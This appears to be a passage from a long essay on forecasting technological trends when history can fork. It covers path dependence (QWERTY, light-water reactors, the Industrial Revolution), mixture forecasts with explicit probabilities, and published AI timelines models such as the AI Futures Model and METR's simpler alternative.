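The winner can therefore be contingent even when the overall rate of adoption or improvement is not. In Puffert's numbers, A and B both gain 1 for every ten adoptions, so after lock-in the leading technology improves at the same pace whether it is A or B. A forecaster can extrapolate its performance without knowing which one leads.

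But this only works if the rivals improve at the same rate. Arthur also considered a case in which they don't, and in which everybody has the same preferences. Puffert reproduces the payoffs:

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a return of 10 from A with 4 from B and picks A, which makes A slightly better for the next adopter, who also picks A. Nobody tries B, although it would have improved three times as fast. A record of this industry would show smooth progress, with no sign that a steeper trend line had been possible.

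### Path dependence without increasing returns

The political scientist Scott Page objects in *Path Dependence* (2006) that people use the term "path dependence" too loosely. He points out that outcomes in the Pólya urn depend on how many reds came before, but not on their order. The formula above confirms this, since it contains k but not the order of the reds. Page calls this weaker property "phat dependence", an anagram, and reserves "path dependence" for cases where the sequence matters.

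Page also argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Arthur's own paper has an example in which they are not sufficient. If all adopters are of one type and both technologies have increasing returns, the one with the higher initial payoff wins every time, and an observer can predict this from the start. Page argues that increasing returns are not necessary because constraints can also create path dependence, since taking one option may rule out another. In his example from American health care, wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but allowed them to offer more benefits. Firms began to provide health insurance, and workers came to expect it.

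Page's other distinction is more useful to a forecaster. History may affect what happens in a given year without affecting where things end up. Page suggests that the California gold strike determined which parts of the American West were settled first, but that people would eventually have moved west anyway. A forecaster with a long horizon can ignore this kind of contingency, but a forecast of where settlers would be in 1852 would have to account for it.

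### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a harder case than keyboards, because the choice of design could have affected costs. Most reactors need a coolant to carry heat away and a moderator to slow the neutrons down. Ordinary "light" water can do both. In the early 1950s, engineers were also working on reactors that used heavy water, graphite and gas, or liquid sodium. Light water now dominates the market, although many considered it inferior. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of the design.

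The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines. It chose light water for the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954, and later removed the sodium-cooled reactor from a second submarine, the *Seawolf*. The first full-scale civilian power station in the United States opened at Shippingport in 1957 with a light-water design derived from the naval programme. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, the state had already funded years of light-water development.

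The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives several reasons for the rapid growth that followed. A government demonstration programme brought reactor designers, manufacturers and electricity companies together while demand for electricity was rising fast. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse also offered complete plants at a fixed price, which removed much of the buyers' risk and won both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. Both sold light-water reactors, and in Cowan's account that design's head start reinforced itself, as in Arthur's model, because each plant gave builders and operators experience with it.

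The Navy's decision was a big one, since it committed a great deal of public money. It was accidental only in relation to the later market, because a submarine's need for a compact reactor has little to do with generating cheap electricity on land. A forecaster in 1955 who knew about the naval programme could reasonably have given light water better than even odds.

The claim that light water was inferior is also hard to test. Comparing a design that engineers have refined over hundreds of plants with one they have built only a few times mostly measures experience. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors for decades, and the results were not encouraging. Its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, did not generate electricity until 1983. But British builders had far fewer plants to learn from.

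It is also unclear whether nuclear electricity became more expensive because the industry settled on light-water reactors. If another design would have become cheaper, the choice of reactor changed the trend itself, as in Arthur's second table. If all the designs would have met the same rising costs, the choice affected only which design won. The price record isn't enough to tell which is true because it covers only the path the industry took.

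### Was the winner worse?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the QWERTY story since 1990, starting with the evidence that a better keyboard existed. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932. David reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001), a mostly sympathetic review, summarises what Liebowitz and Margolis found when they tracked down the Navy's report. The study had several faults, including a truncated sample of QWERTY typists. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's top expert in time-and-motion studies and may have helped to run it. In 1956 Earle Strong ran an apparently more careful experiment for the General Services Administration, the US government's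 procurement agency. He concluded that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout had no advantage over further training on QWERTY and would never pay for itself. Puffert adds that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard, but much weaker evidence against the claim that QWERTY won by chance, because quality can't explain which layout won if the two are equally good.

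Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims and illustrate them with VHS and Beta, two rival formats for video recorders:

- **First-degree** path dependence: the formats were equally good, and an arbitrary early lead decided the contest. Nobody lost by it.
- **Second-degree**: Beta turned out to be better, but buyers could not have known this when they chose. They regret the result, but they made no mistake given what they knew.
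- **Third-degree**: people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better, and had a feasible way to get it, but ended up with VHS anyway.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common. They argue that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and they doubt that it lasts, because somebody could make money by correcting the error. In Arthur's second table, for instance, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money later.

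Puffert replies that the company would have to foresee B's later payoffs, which people can't do with a new and unproven technology. Lock-in may come before anyone knows which option is better. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the mechanism David proposed. They suggested that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that makers did so in the years that mattered. David has said he meant the article as an illustration, which Lewin finds hard to reconcile with his opening promise to tell a true story.

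More recent work has not settled the argument. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post by Jane Takes On History, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no examples. But in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay used probability theory and simple search experiments and found strong support for David and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY. Kay also found, in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their time.

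Kay's two findings are compatible. The economists were mainly arguing about whether markets make avoidable mistakes, but a forecaster needs to know whether the outcome could have been different. Even first-degree path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis grant, is enough to make the winner unpredictable.

Railway gauge is a better example than QWERTY because it doesn't depend on disputed typing tests. Puffert explains that the engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he had worked on near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred a broader gauge, but new lines had to connect with old ones, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's.

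### Chance in the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied the same reasoning to a much larger event, the Industrial Revolution. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper later published as an article in 1977, Crafts (1975) argued that historians could not answer one of their favourite questions, why England industrialised first.

Other historians had already argued that the Industrial Revolution began in cotton and that the decisive inventions were James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. This narrowed the question to why two Englishmen made them. Crafts imagined a regression that would explain the date of these inventions by a set of causes, such as wages or farming methods, plus an error term for everything else. There was only one first industrial revolution, so the regression would have a single observation,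 and nobody could separate the causes from the error. Some features of the English economy that historians credit with its success might even have held it back.

He compared this to football. Walsall, a minor club, beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0 in a cup tie in the 1930s, but few people would conclude that Walsall was the better team. In the same way, England's victory doesn't show that England had the better chance.

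Crafts separated this question from that of why the Industrial Revolution happened in the eighteenth century at all. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that from 1700 England had a 3% chance each year of making the decisive inventions and France had a 2% chance. The probability that at least one of them would succeed within 100 years is over 99%, but the probability that England would be first is about 60%. Given these odds, a forecaster in 1700 could have been almost certain that the breakthrough would happen by 1800 but unsure where.

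At least one of Crafts's critics, the economic historian W. W. Rostow, accepted that first half. In a passage Crafts quotes, Rostow had written that if Britain had not led, an industrial take-off would probably have followed before long elsewhere in Europe or in the United States. But Rostow did not accept that Britain's lead was luck, and in 1978 he published a reply called *No Random Walk*. The historian David Landes also disputed the role of luck in *What Room for Accident in History?* (1994), arguing that so large a change needed large causes and that Britain had advantages across many industries, not only in cotton.

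Landes's point has some force even on Crafts's own terms. A team may win one cup tie by luck, but a team that wins all season is probably good. If Britain led in cotton, iron and steam, its success is similarly harder to attribute to luck. But the three leads were not entirely independent, since cotton mills bought steam engines and steam engines needed good iron, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes would be.

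In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps by which people improve and adapt existing techniques. He thought that microinventions respond to prices and profits, while macroinventions depend much more on luck and individual genius. He credited Britain with a particular talent for microinventions and noted that it took several major inventions, such as chlorine bleaching, from the Continent.

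Crafts took up the term in his reply to Landes, *Macroinventions, Economic Growth, and "Industrial Revolution" in Britain and France* (1995), which compared the record of macroinventions with trend growth. The two need separate explanations. A country might get a famous invention by luck, but luck in one year can't easily keep its industry growing faster for decades. Growth also doesn't necessarily follow soon after an invention. Crafts's *Industrialization* (2014) discusses why steam power took so long to have a significant effect on productivity. On this view, chance has the most influence over who makes the breakthrough, and the capacity for improvement has more influence over the trend.

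### Inventions made more than once

Several people often make the same breakthrough independently, which would be strange if breakthroughs depended heavily on particular people. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that inventions come when a culture needs them and has the necessary components, so that no single inventor is indispensable.

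Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton thought multiples were the normal pattern. He argued that many discoveries seemed to be exceptions only because other scientists had stopped work when they heard somebody had beaten them.

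This is good evidence that one accident to one inventor could not postpone a technology indefinitely. It is weaker evidence that inventions are inevitable at a given time. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in the 1960s that chance alone would produce many multiples if enough people were looking. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts successful discoverers at random, following a Poisson distribution with an average of μ per discovery. The ratio of doubles to triples is then 3/μ. Merton counted 179 doubles and 51 triples, a ratio of about 3.5, so μ is about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes in the period is then e^−0.85, or about 43%.

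The calculation is crude. It predicts about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, while Merton counted 17, which suggests that some discoveries were much riper than others. But it shows that a long list of multiples is compatible with many missed opportunities, since those would not appear on the list.

Genetics is an example of both. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and few scientists noticed. In 1900 several botanists reported the same laws within months of each other. The rediscovery looks inevitable, but it took 34 years, and a delay that long may matter as much to a forecaster as the discovery itself.

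Multiple invention is also weak evidence of which version will win. If David's count is right, 51 people invented a typewriter before Sholes. Somebody was almost bound to sell a successful one, but that did not make QWERTYUIOP a likely top row.

### Trends that firms plan by

The trend line itself may be contingent. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that a trend such as Moore's law persists partly because people in the industry expect it to. A company designing a chip must assume how many transistors manufacturers will be able to fit on it when it goes on sale. Equipment makers need to know what their customers will want by then. If they all plan for the usual doubling, each invests enough to avoid falling behind, and the doubling happens. In the 1990s the semiconductor industry began to make this planning explicit by publishing shared roadmaps of the advances it would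 need and when.

On this view, Moore's law resembles QWERTY in that each firm keeps to the schedule because the others do. The industry might have settled on a slower schedule, and it could abandon the present one if firms stopped believing in it, even if the physics had not changed. The slope of the trend would then change without a technical cause, and forecasters could not see the change coming from data on past performance.

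But expectations can't be the whole explanation. Forecasters expected cheap nuclear power in America for decades, and it remained expensive. Many of the products in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, such as beer and the sweetener sorbitol, became cheaper fairly steadily without a famous law for their makers to follow. MacKenzie's argument probably explains the unusual regularity of Moore's law better than it explains why technologies improve in general.

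In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out the key training method by the 1980s, but the networks did not take off until the early 2010s, when researchers ran them on graphics processors, chips designed mainly for video games. Companies then built new chips to suit neural networks, which made it more expensive to pursue ideas that needed something different. As with reactors, nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done with equal investment.

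## The case for putting forks into a forecast as probabilities

It may be possible to calculate the probability of an outcome even when nobody can predict it. In Arthur's contest between two technologies, an observer could not name the winner at the start but could work out technology A's chance of winning at every stage. Forecasters who model forks treat contingency the same way, using a mixture of trend lines, each weighted by its probability.

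### The running example in full

In the opening example, the measure doubles five times in ten years on the slow branch and, with a probability of 20%, ten times on the fast one. A forecaster who has to give a single number could choose any of these:

| Summary | How to get it | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | More than half of the probability is on the slow branch | 32-fold |
| Mean | 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 1,024 | 230-fold |
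| Average of the logarithms | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 doublings | 64-fold |

Neither branch ends at 64-fold or 230-fold. Six doublings in ten years would be a trend line with a doubling time of 20 months, and the measure doesn't follow that line on either branch.

The right way to summarize a forecast depends on what it will be used for. An insurer whose payouts will rise in proportion to the measure needs the mean. Each percentage point of fork probability adds about 10 to the mean but doesn't change the median, as long as the fork's probability stays below 50%. Two forecasters who give the fork 10% and 30% would therefore have the same median, 32-fold, with means of 131-fold and 330-fold.

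### How much spread a fork adds

Outcomes also vary within each branch. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's lecture notes, *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, give the rule for combining this uncertainty with uncertainty about which branch will occur. By the law of total variance, the variance of the mixture is the average of the variances within the branches plus the variance of the branch means.

For a single fork the second part is simple. Suppose that the fork has probability p and that the branch means are d doublings apart. The overall mean then lies pd above the slow branch and (1 − p)d below the fast one. Weighting the squares of those distances by the probabilities gives

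(1 − p) × p²d² + p × (1 − p)²d² = p(1 − p)d²

With p = 0.2 and d = 5, the fork adds 0.16 × 25 = 4 to the variance. If the scatter on each branch has a standard deviation of one doubling, the total variance is 5, and four-fifths of it comes from the fork. A longer record of past growth might help the forecaster estimate the slope of each branch more precisely, but it would not change the variance that comes from the fork.

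The variance alone doesn't show where the probability lies. The table compares the mixture with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and with a forecast that leaves the fork out.

| Growth in ten years | No fork | Mixture | Bell curve with the mixture's mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128- to 256-fold | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| More than 512-fold | 0.003% | 17% | 9% |

So a forecaster who responds to a possible fork by widening the error bars gives too much probability to the middle and too little to the fast branch.

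Steinhardt and Jagadeesan warn against a similar mistake in simulations, which is to draw one result from every branch and average them. The averages fall between the branches, where almost no outcomes should occur. To sample from a mixture, the forecaster first picks a branch at random and then draws a result from that branch.

Their simplest interval for a mixture, one standard deviation either side of the mean, has the same weakness. In the example it runs from about 14-fold to 300-fold. The measure would land inside it about 72% of the time, close to the 70% they intend, but most of the remaining outcomes are on the fast branch, around 1,024-fold, and someone who saw only the interval wouldn't know about them.

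The notes also cover a different problem, in which several forecasts are noisy estimates of one quantity. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is each forecast's standard deviation, and the combined estimate is more precise than any single forecast. Steinhardt prefers weights closer to 1/σ in practice, because errors are rarely independent. For example, two forecasts might predict 5 and 10 doublings, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both estimate the same outcome, the best estimate is 7.5 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they describe two equally likely futures, the mean is still 7.5, but the standard deviation is 2.7. The forecasts don't show which case applies, so the forecaster has to decide whether they differ because of measurement error or because the future could go either way.

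### A median between two unlike worlds

The median looks safe in the running example because the slow branch is much more likely. If the two branches were equally likely, the median would be 181-fold growth, in the middle of the band that has only a 2% chance. Growth would be equally likely to fall above or below that figure, but a planner who prepared for it would be preparing for something that almost certainly won't happen. The median also becomes unstable near even odds. With the scatter above, it rises from 63-fold to about 520-fold as the fork's probability goes from 40% to 60%.

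This also matters for forecasts of AI, which often take the form of a median date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will automate most research in about 2029 if present methods are enough and in about 2050 if they are not, and considers the two equally likely. The median might be 2039, a year in which the forecaster expects nothing in particular to happen. A government that prepared for 2039 would be ten years late if present methods were enough, and would have spent its money early if they were not.

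People who write detailed scenarios face the same choice between a median and a branch. *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows one course of events in which AI systems take over AI research. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland says the story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. Everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one.

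A story can follow only one branch, so using the most likely year is reasonable. But that year is a poor substitute for the distribution. Lifland's own median for the scenario's first major milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human coders, was 2030. He accepts that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but thinks the detail is worth the lower likelihood.

### Forks without a date

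For a fork that could open in any year, the simplest model is a constant yearly hazard rate, h. The chance that it opens within T years is then

1 − (1 − h)^T

Setting this to 20% over ten years gives h = 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2% a year. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, from the same course as Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's notes, applies the method to Joe Biden in his first year as president. It takes a death rate of 5.1% a year for a man of 78 from actuarial tables and, with a little over three years of the term left, gives him about a 15% chance of dying in office.

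If the hazard rate is constant, a fork doesn't become more likely to open in the next year because it hasn't opened yet. If a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of opening within ten years and five years pass without it, the chance that it opens in the next five is about 11%. A forecaster who still gives 20% for the original deadline has in effect roughly doubled the hazard rate.

The date also changes how much the fork matters. If it opens after s years, the measure grows at the old pace for s years and at twice the pace for the remaining 10 − s, so the number of doublings is

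s/2 + (10 − s) = 10 − s/2

If all dates within the ten years are equally likely, s averages 5 and the fork branch averages 7.5 doublings, not 10. A constant hazard makes early dates slightly more likely, which raises the average only to 7.6. This table leaves out the ordinary scatter:

| | Fork opens at the start | Fork opens at a random date |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| Average of the logarithms | 64-fold | 45-fold |
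| Mean | 230-fold | 83-fold |
| Chance of more than 512-fold growth | 20% | 4% |

Most of the alarming figures in the first column thus depended on the fork opening immediately. But the effect grows quickly with the forecast horizon, because a longer horizon makes the fork more likely to open and leaves more time for its effects to accumulate. The possible fork adds an average of about half a doubling over 10 years and nearly two doublings over 20 years at the same hazard rate.

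Every path in this model has a sharp corner where the doubling time changes, but the average of the paths bends upwards gradually. A forecast that shows only the average therefore looks like a slowly accelerating trend, even if its author expects a sudden change.

### Jumps, regimes and new breaks

Statisticians and economists have built fuller models of this kind, mostly for share prices and national economies. Three of them suit different kinds of fork.

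The economist Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who counted multiple discoveries, published *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* in 1976. Share prices mostly drift and jitter, but now and then important news makes one leap. Merton added random leaps to the usual drift and noise, which gives what economists call a jump-diffusion. In yearly steps, the logarithm of a technology's performance would follow

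y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t) + (the sum of that year's jumps)

where the number of jumps follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ a year. Without the last term, this is Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift. Merton's formula for the price of an option is itself a mixture. When the sizes of the jumps follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, he works out the price for no jumps, one jump, two jumps and so on, and weights each by a Poisson probability. The technological counterpart is a jump in level.

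A forecaster could represent changes of slope with the regime-switching model in James Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* (1989). Hamilton assumed that the American economy is always in one of two hidden states, each with its own growth rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. When he fitted the model to quarterly output from the early 1950s to 1984, output grew by about 1.2% a quarter in one state and shrank by about 0.4% in the other. The growing state had about a 90% chance of lasting another quarter and the shrinking state about a 75% chance, so their average lengths would be roughly ten quarters and four quarters.

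Forecasters can't directly observe which regime the measure is in, so they use the model to infer it from growth. Suppose that the measure in the running example has a 2.2% chance each year of entering its fast regime, that yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, and that the measure then doubles in one year. A year like that is about four times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fork has occurred rises from 2.2% to about 8%. A second such year raises it to 32%, and a third to 66%. The forecaster would need three such years to think the fork more likely than not, and by then the measure would be at almost three times the level of its old trend line.

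Hamilton's economy switches between two familiar states, whereas a new technology may start to improve at a rate nobody has seen before. Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann allow for this in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006). They treat each stretch between breaks as a draw from a common distribution, which they estimate from the sizes and lengths of past stretches. To forecast, they allow for new breaks before the target date and draw new growth rates, or other parameters, from that distribution. In tests on American Treasury bill rates, this method produced better forecasts than a range of alternatives.

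A similar forecast for a technology would give some probability to a slope steeper than any on record, and some to a stall. Estimating these probabilities would require several past breaks in the trend, and most technologies have records too short to contain them. Using breaks from other technologies would help only if the new one resembles those technologies.

### When forks can be left out

A forecaster can ignore many forks safely, because a large number of small ones looks the same as ordinary noise. Take two technologies whose jumps are equally likely to go up or down:

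- The first has ten small jumps a year, each of about 7%, or 0.1 doublings.
- The second has one eightfold jump, or 3 doublings, every 90 years on average.

Over ten years, the jumps contribute the same variance in both cases. The first technology has 100 jumps, each with variance 0.01, for a total of 1. The second averages one-ninth of a jump, which contributes 3²/9, also 1.

The two cases call for very different forecasts. In the first, the jumps add up to a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the chance of ending three or more doublings from the trend is about 0.3%. A random walk with drift describes this technology well, and a separate term for jumps would add nothing. In the second, there is an 89% chance that no jump occurs. If one does, the measure ends up at about eight times its trend value or one eighth of it. The forecaster should list these as separate outcomes.

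How much a fork matters to a forecast depends on how many forks of that kind to expect before the target date. Their effects average out if there are dozens, but not if the expected number is well under one. In Hamilton's figures, an economy would enter a recession nearly three times in ten years. Someone forecasting output two quarters ahead needs to know whether a recession is about to start, but someone forecasting it 20 years ahead can mostly use the average growth rate.

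Changes of slope average out less easily than jumps, because each one keeps moving the path further from the old trend until another reverses it. If the slope follows a random walk, the variance of the forecast error eventually grows with the cube of the horizon.

### Mixing a base rate with a trend

The lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* distinguish trend forecasts from base-rate forecasts, which assume that the near future will resemble the average of recent cases. The two often conflict. In early 2020, the trend in Covid cases implied lockdowns, while the base rate of lockdowns was close to zero, and the trend proved right. For Tesla, the notes favour the base rate for the American economy over the trend in the company's revenue. But they leave the general question of which to follow as an exercise for the students.

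CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses the mixtures that Steinhardt teaches. In its example, recent history suggests three to four years between major AI breakthroughs, while the growth of computing power suggests one and a half to two. The chapter says a combined model might predict two to three years, with wider confidence intervals.

The chapter's answer of two to three years is exactly the gap between the two ranges. If each range covers about 70% of its own forecast, as in Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's rule of thumb, a mixture of the two forecasts gives that gap only about a 16% chance. With equal weights, their formula for the interval gives roughly 1.7 to 3.6 years. The chapter's answer would be sensible if both methods were noisy measurements of a single waiting time. But if the disagreement is about whether computing power determines how fast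 breakthroughs come, the forecast should have two peaks.

### What the AI Futures Model does with forks

The most elaborate public attempt to forecast AI this way is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The model starts from the time horizon, which is measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors extend the trend in time horizons, guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and work out how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) reaching that horizon would take.

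They then allow the trend line to bend. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI may speed up AI research, and each doubling of the time horizon may come more easily than the last, which they call superexponential growth. They run the model many times with different parameter values to produce a distribution of dates.

This model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous one. Most of the change came from better modelling, which moved their views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median parameters, an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, went from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divides the five years roughly as follows:

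| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates of various parameters | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the first item was a bug fix. The old model had also unintentionally assumed that software doesn't get harder to improve. A trend forecaster could take this as proof that elaborate models are unreliable. It also shows that the spread from a single model understates the uncertainty, because every run shares the same mistakes. By the law of total variance, a forecast's uncertainty should also include the differences between plausible models. Lifland allows for these informally. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages, and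 moved the date by which he is 90% confident it will arrive from 2062 to 2085.

The model does contain something like a fork, though it gets there without a separate branch. After AI has automated its own research, each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, if better research judgement is the only thing driving it. In the median case, b is about 1.2. In 38% of simulations it is below 1. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year. With b = 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. With b = 0.7 they take a little over three. The parameter varies continuously, but its two sides lead to very different worlds. (The full model also includes growth in computing power, which softens the contrast.)

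The model treats better methods as a steady improvement in software, whose speed depends on labour, computing power and research judgement. It does not include new paradigms as breakthroughs that arrive at random dates and change the slope. Kokotajlo wonders in a parenthesis whether to model them as a yearly percentage chance of a change of slope, which is the hazard rate described above. He also remarks in a footnote that even if the time horizon leaps suddenly, the probability that the leap has happened rises fairly smoothly, because its date is uncertain.

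That is a fair defence of a smooth curve as a summary of many possible paths, but the individual paths shouldn't be smooth too, since a company or a government will live through only one of them. Kokotajlo might answer that the order of events makes a separate branch unnecessary. He thinks AI may automate most AI research without a new paradigm, and that paradigm shifts, such as systems that keep learning after training, would soon follow. If he is right, faster research would cause the fork. But if research can't speed up without the new paradigm, the model leaves out the event that the rest of the forecast depends on.

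The group also had to decide which trend the time horizon was following, because it had grown faster since 2024 than before. Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking the speed-up was temporary, because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and couldn't keep doing so at the same pace. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was the start of a superexponential rise. With his other parameters unchanged, a plain exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, while an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

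Three months later, new data favoured the faster trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time most of the change came from new measurements and newly tested AI systems, although Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

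By August the group was using an explicit mixture. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways: from the time horizon, from the leading AI company's revenue, and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each author weights the three estimates and combines them.

The simplest version of the uplift method uses three median estimates from Kokotajlo: AI currently doubles programmers' speed, the gain (the speed-up multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would come in the spring of 2028.

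Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him slightly more confident. The term for differences between branches in the variance formula was therefore close to zero. But he had guessed the parameters for all three methods himself, and the authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share one model of how fast AI improves. Mixing them accounts for uncertainty about which yardstick to use, but a new paradigm could make all three wrong at once.

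Halstead, by contrast, added real branches to his forecast of what follows. He capped the time between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task at two years, five years, ten years, or not at all, with a 25% chance of each, because the model omits the automation of chip-making. He also gave a 25% chance to a minimum of six months, in case of bottlenecks that the model misses. The caps guarantee at least a 50% probability that the gap lasts five years or less, whatever the rest of the model implies. A few round numbers can therefore determine much of a complicated forecast, but readers can see them and object.

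The group's forecasts deliberately leave out one large fork, which is whether a government imposes a slowdown. Since August they have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of the forecasters made this assumption and others didn't, which shows how easily a branch can drop out of a forecast without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Parameters that a short record cannot fix

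The main objection is that each branch adds at least two numbers, a probability and a slope, which can't be estimated reliably from short records. Thomas Kwa makes this case in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them, which controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, could alone move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter, because the time horizon is too poorly defined for very long tasks. A model this flexible can also fit past data for the wrong reasons.

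Even the simplest forks are hard to detect, even in good data. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* compares plain exponential growth with three alternatives: a sudden acceleration, a discontinuous break, and growth whose rate keeps rising. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch found that none of the alternatives was robustly better than the plain exponential, but it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

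Kwa's own model has eight parameters and deliberately leaves out superexponential growth. Its median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research is in 2032. He concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This weakens the objection somewhat, because the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the extra parameters. But he thinks even his simpler model probably can't be tested against data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

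Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. Both exceptions are forks. He describes the wall as a slowdown around 2030 in the growth of computing power and staff, with no new architecture and nothing else worth spending money on. But he doesn't give it a probability, so readers can't tell how much confidence to place in the 2036 date.

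Defenders of branches also reply more generally that a single line gives the fork a probability too, namely zero, and that a short record supports zero barely better than many other values. If the chance of a fork were 2.2% a year, a technology would still go ten years without one 80% of the time. At 10% a year, it would do so 35% of the time. Ten years without a fork are therefore only 1.25 times as likely if the fork is impossible as they are if its yearly chance is 2.2%.

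The forecaster also doesn't need to know the probability exactly. *Combining Forecasts*, an earlier post from Steinhardt's course, uses the example of whether a book would stay among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction titles for another week. One comparison with past bestsellers suggests a chance of one in three, another suggests one in five, and weighting them equally gives about 27%. The forecast for a single yes-or-no event depends only on this average, so a forecaster torn evenly between 10% and 30% for a fork should make the same forecast as one who is sure of 20%.

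The reply works well against a trend line without error bars, but less well against careful extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond's error bars already include breaks at the rate seen in past data, so their method doesn't set the probability of a break to zero. Each branch added to a forecast also gives the forecaster another chance to steer it towards a preferred result, which is harder to do with a fixed rule.

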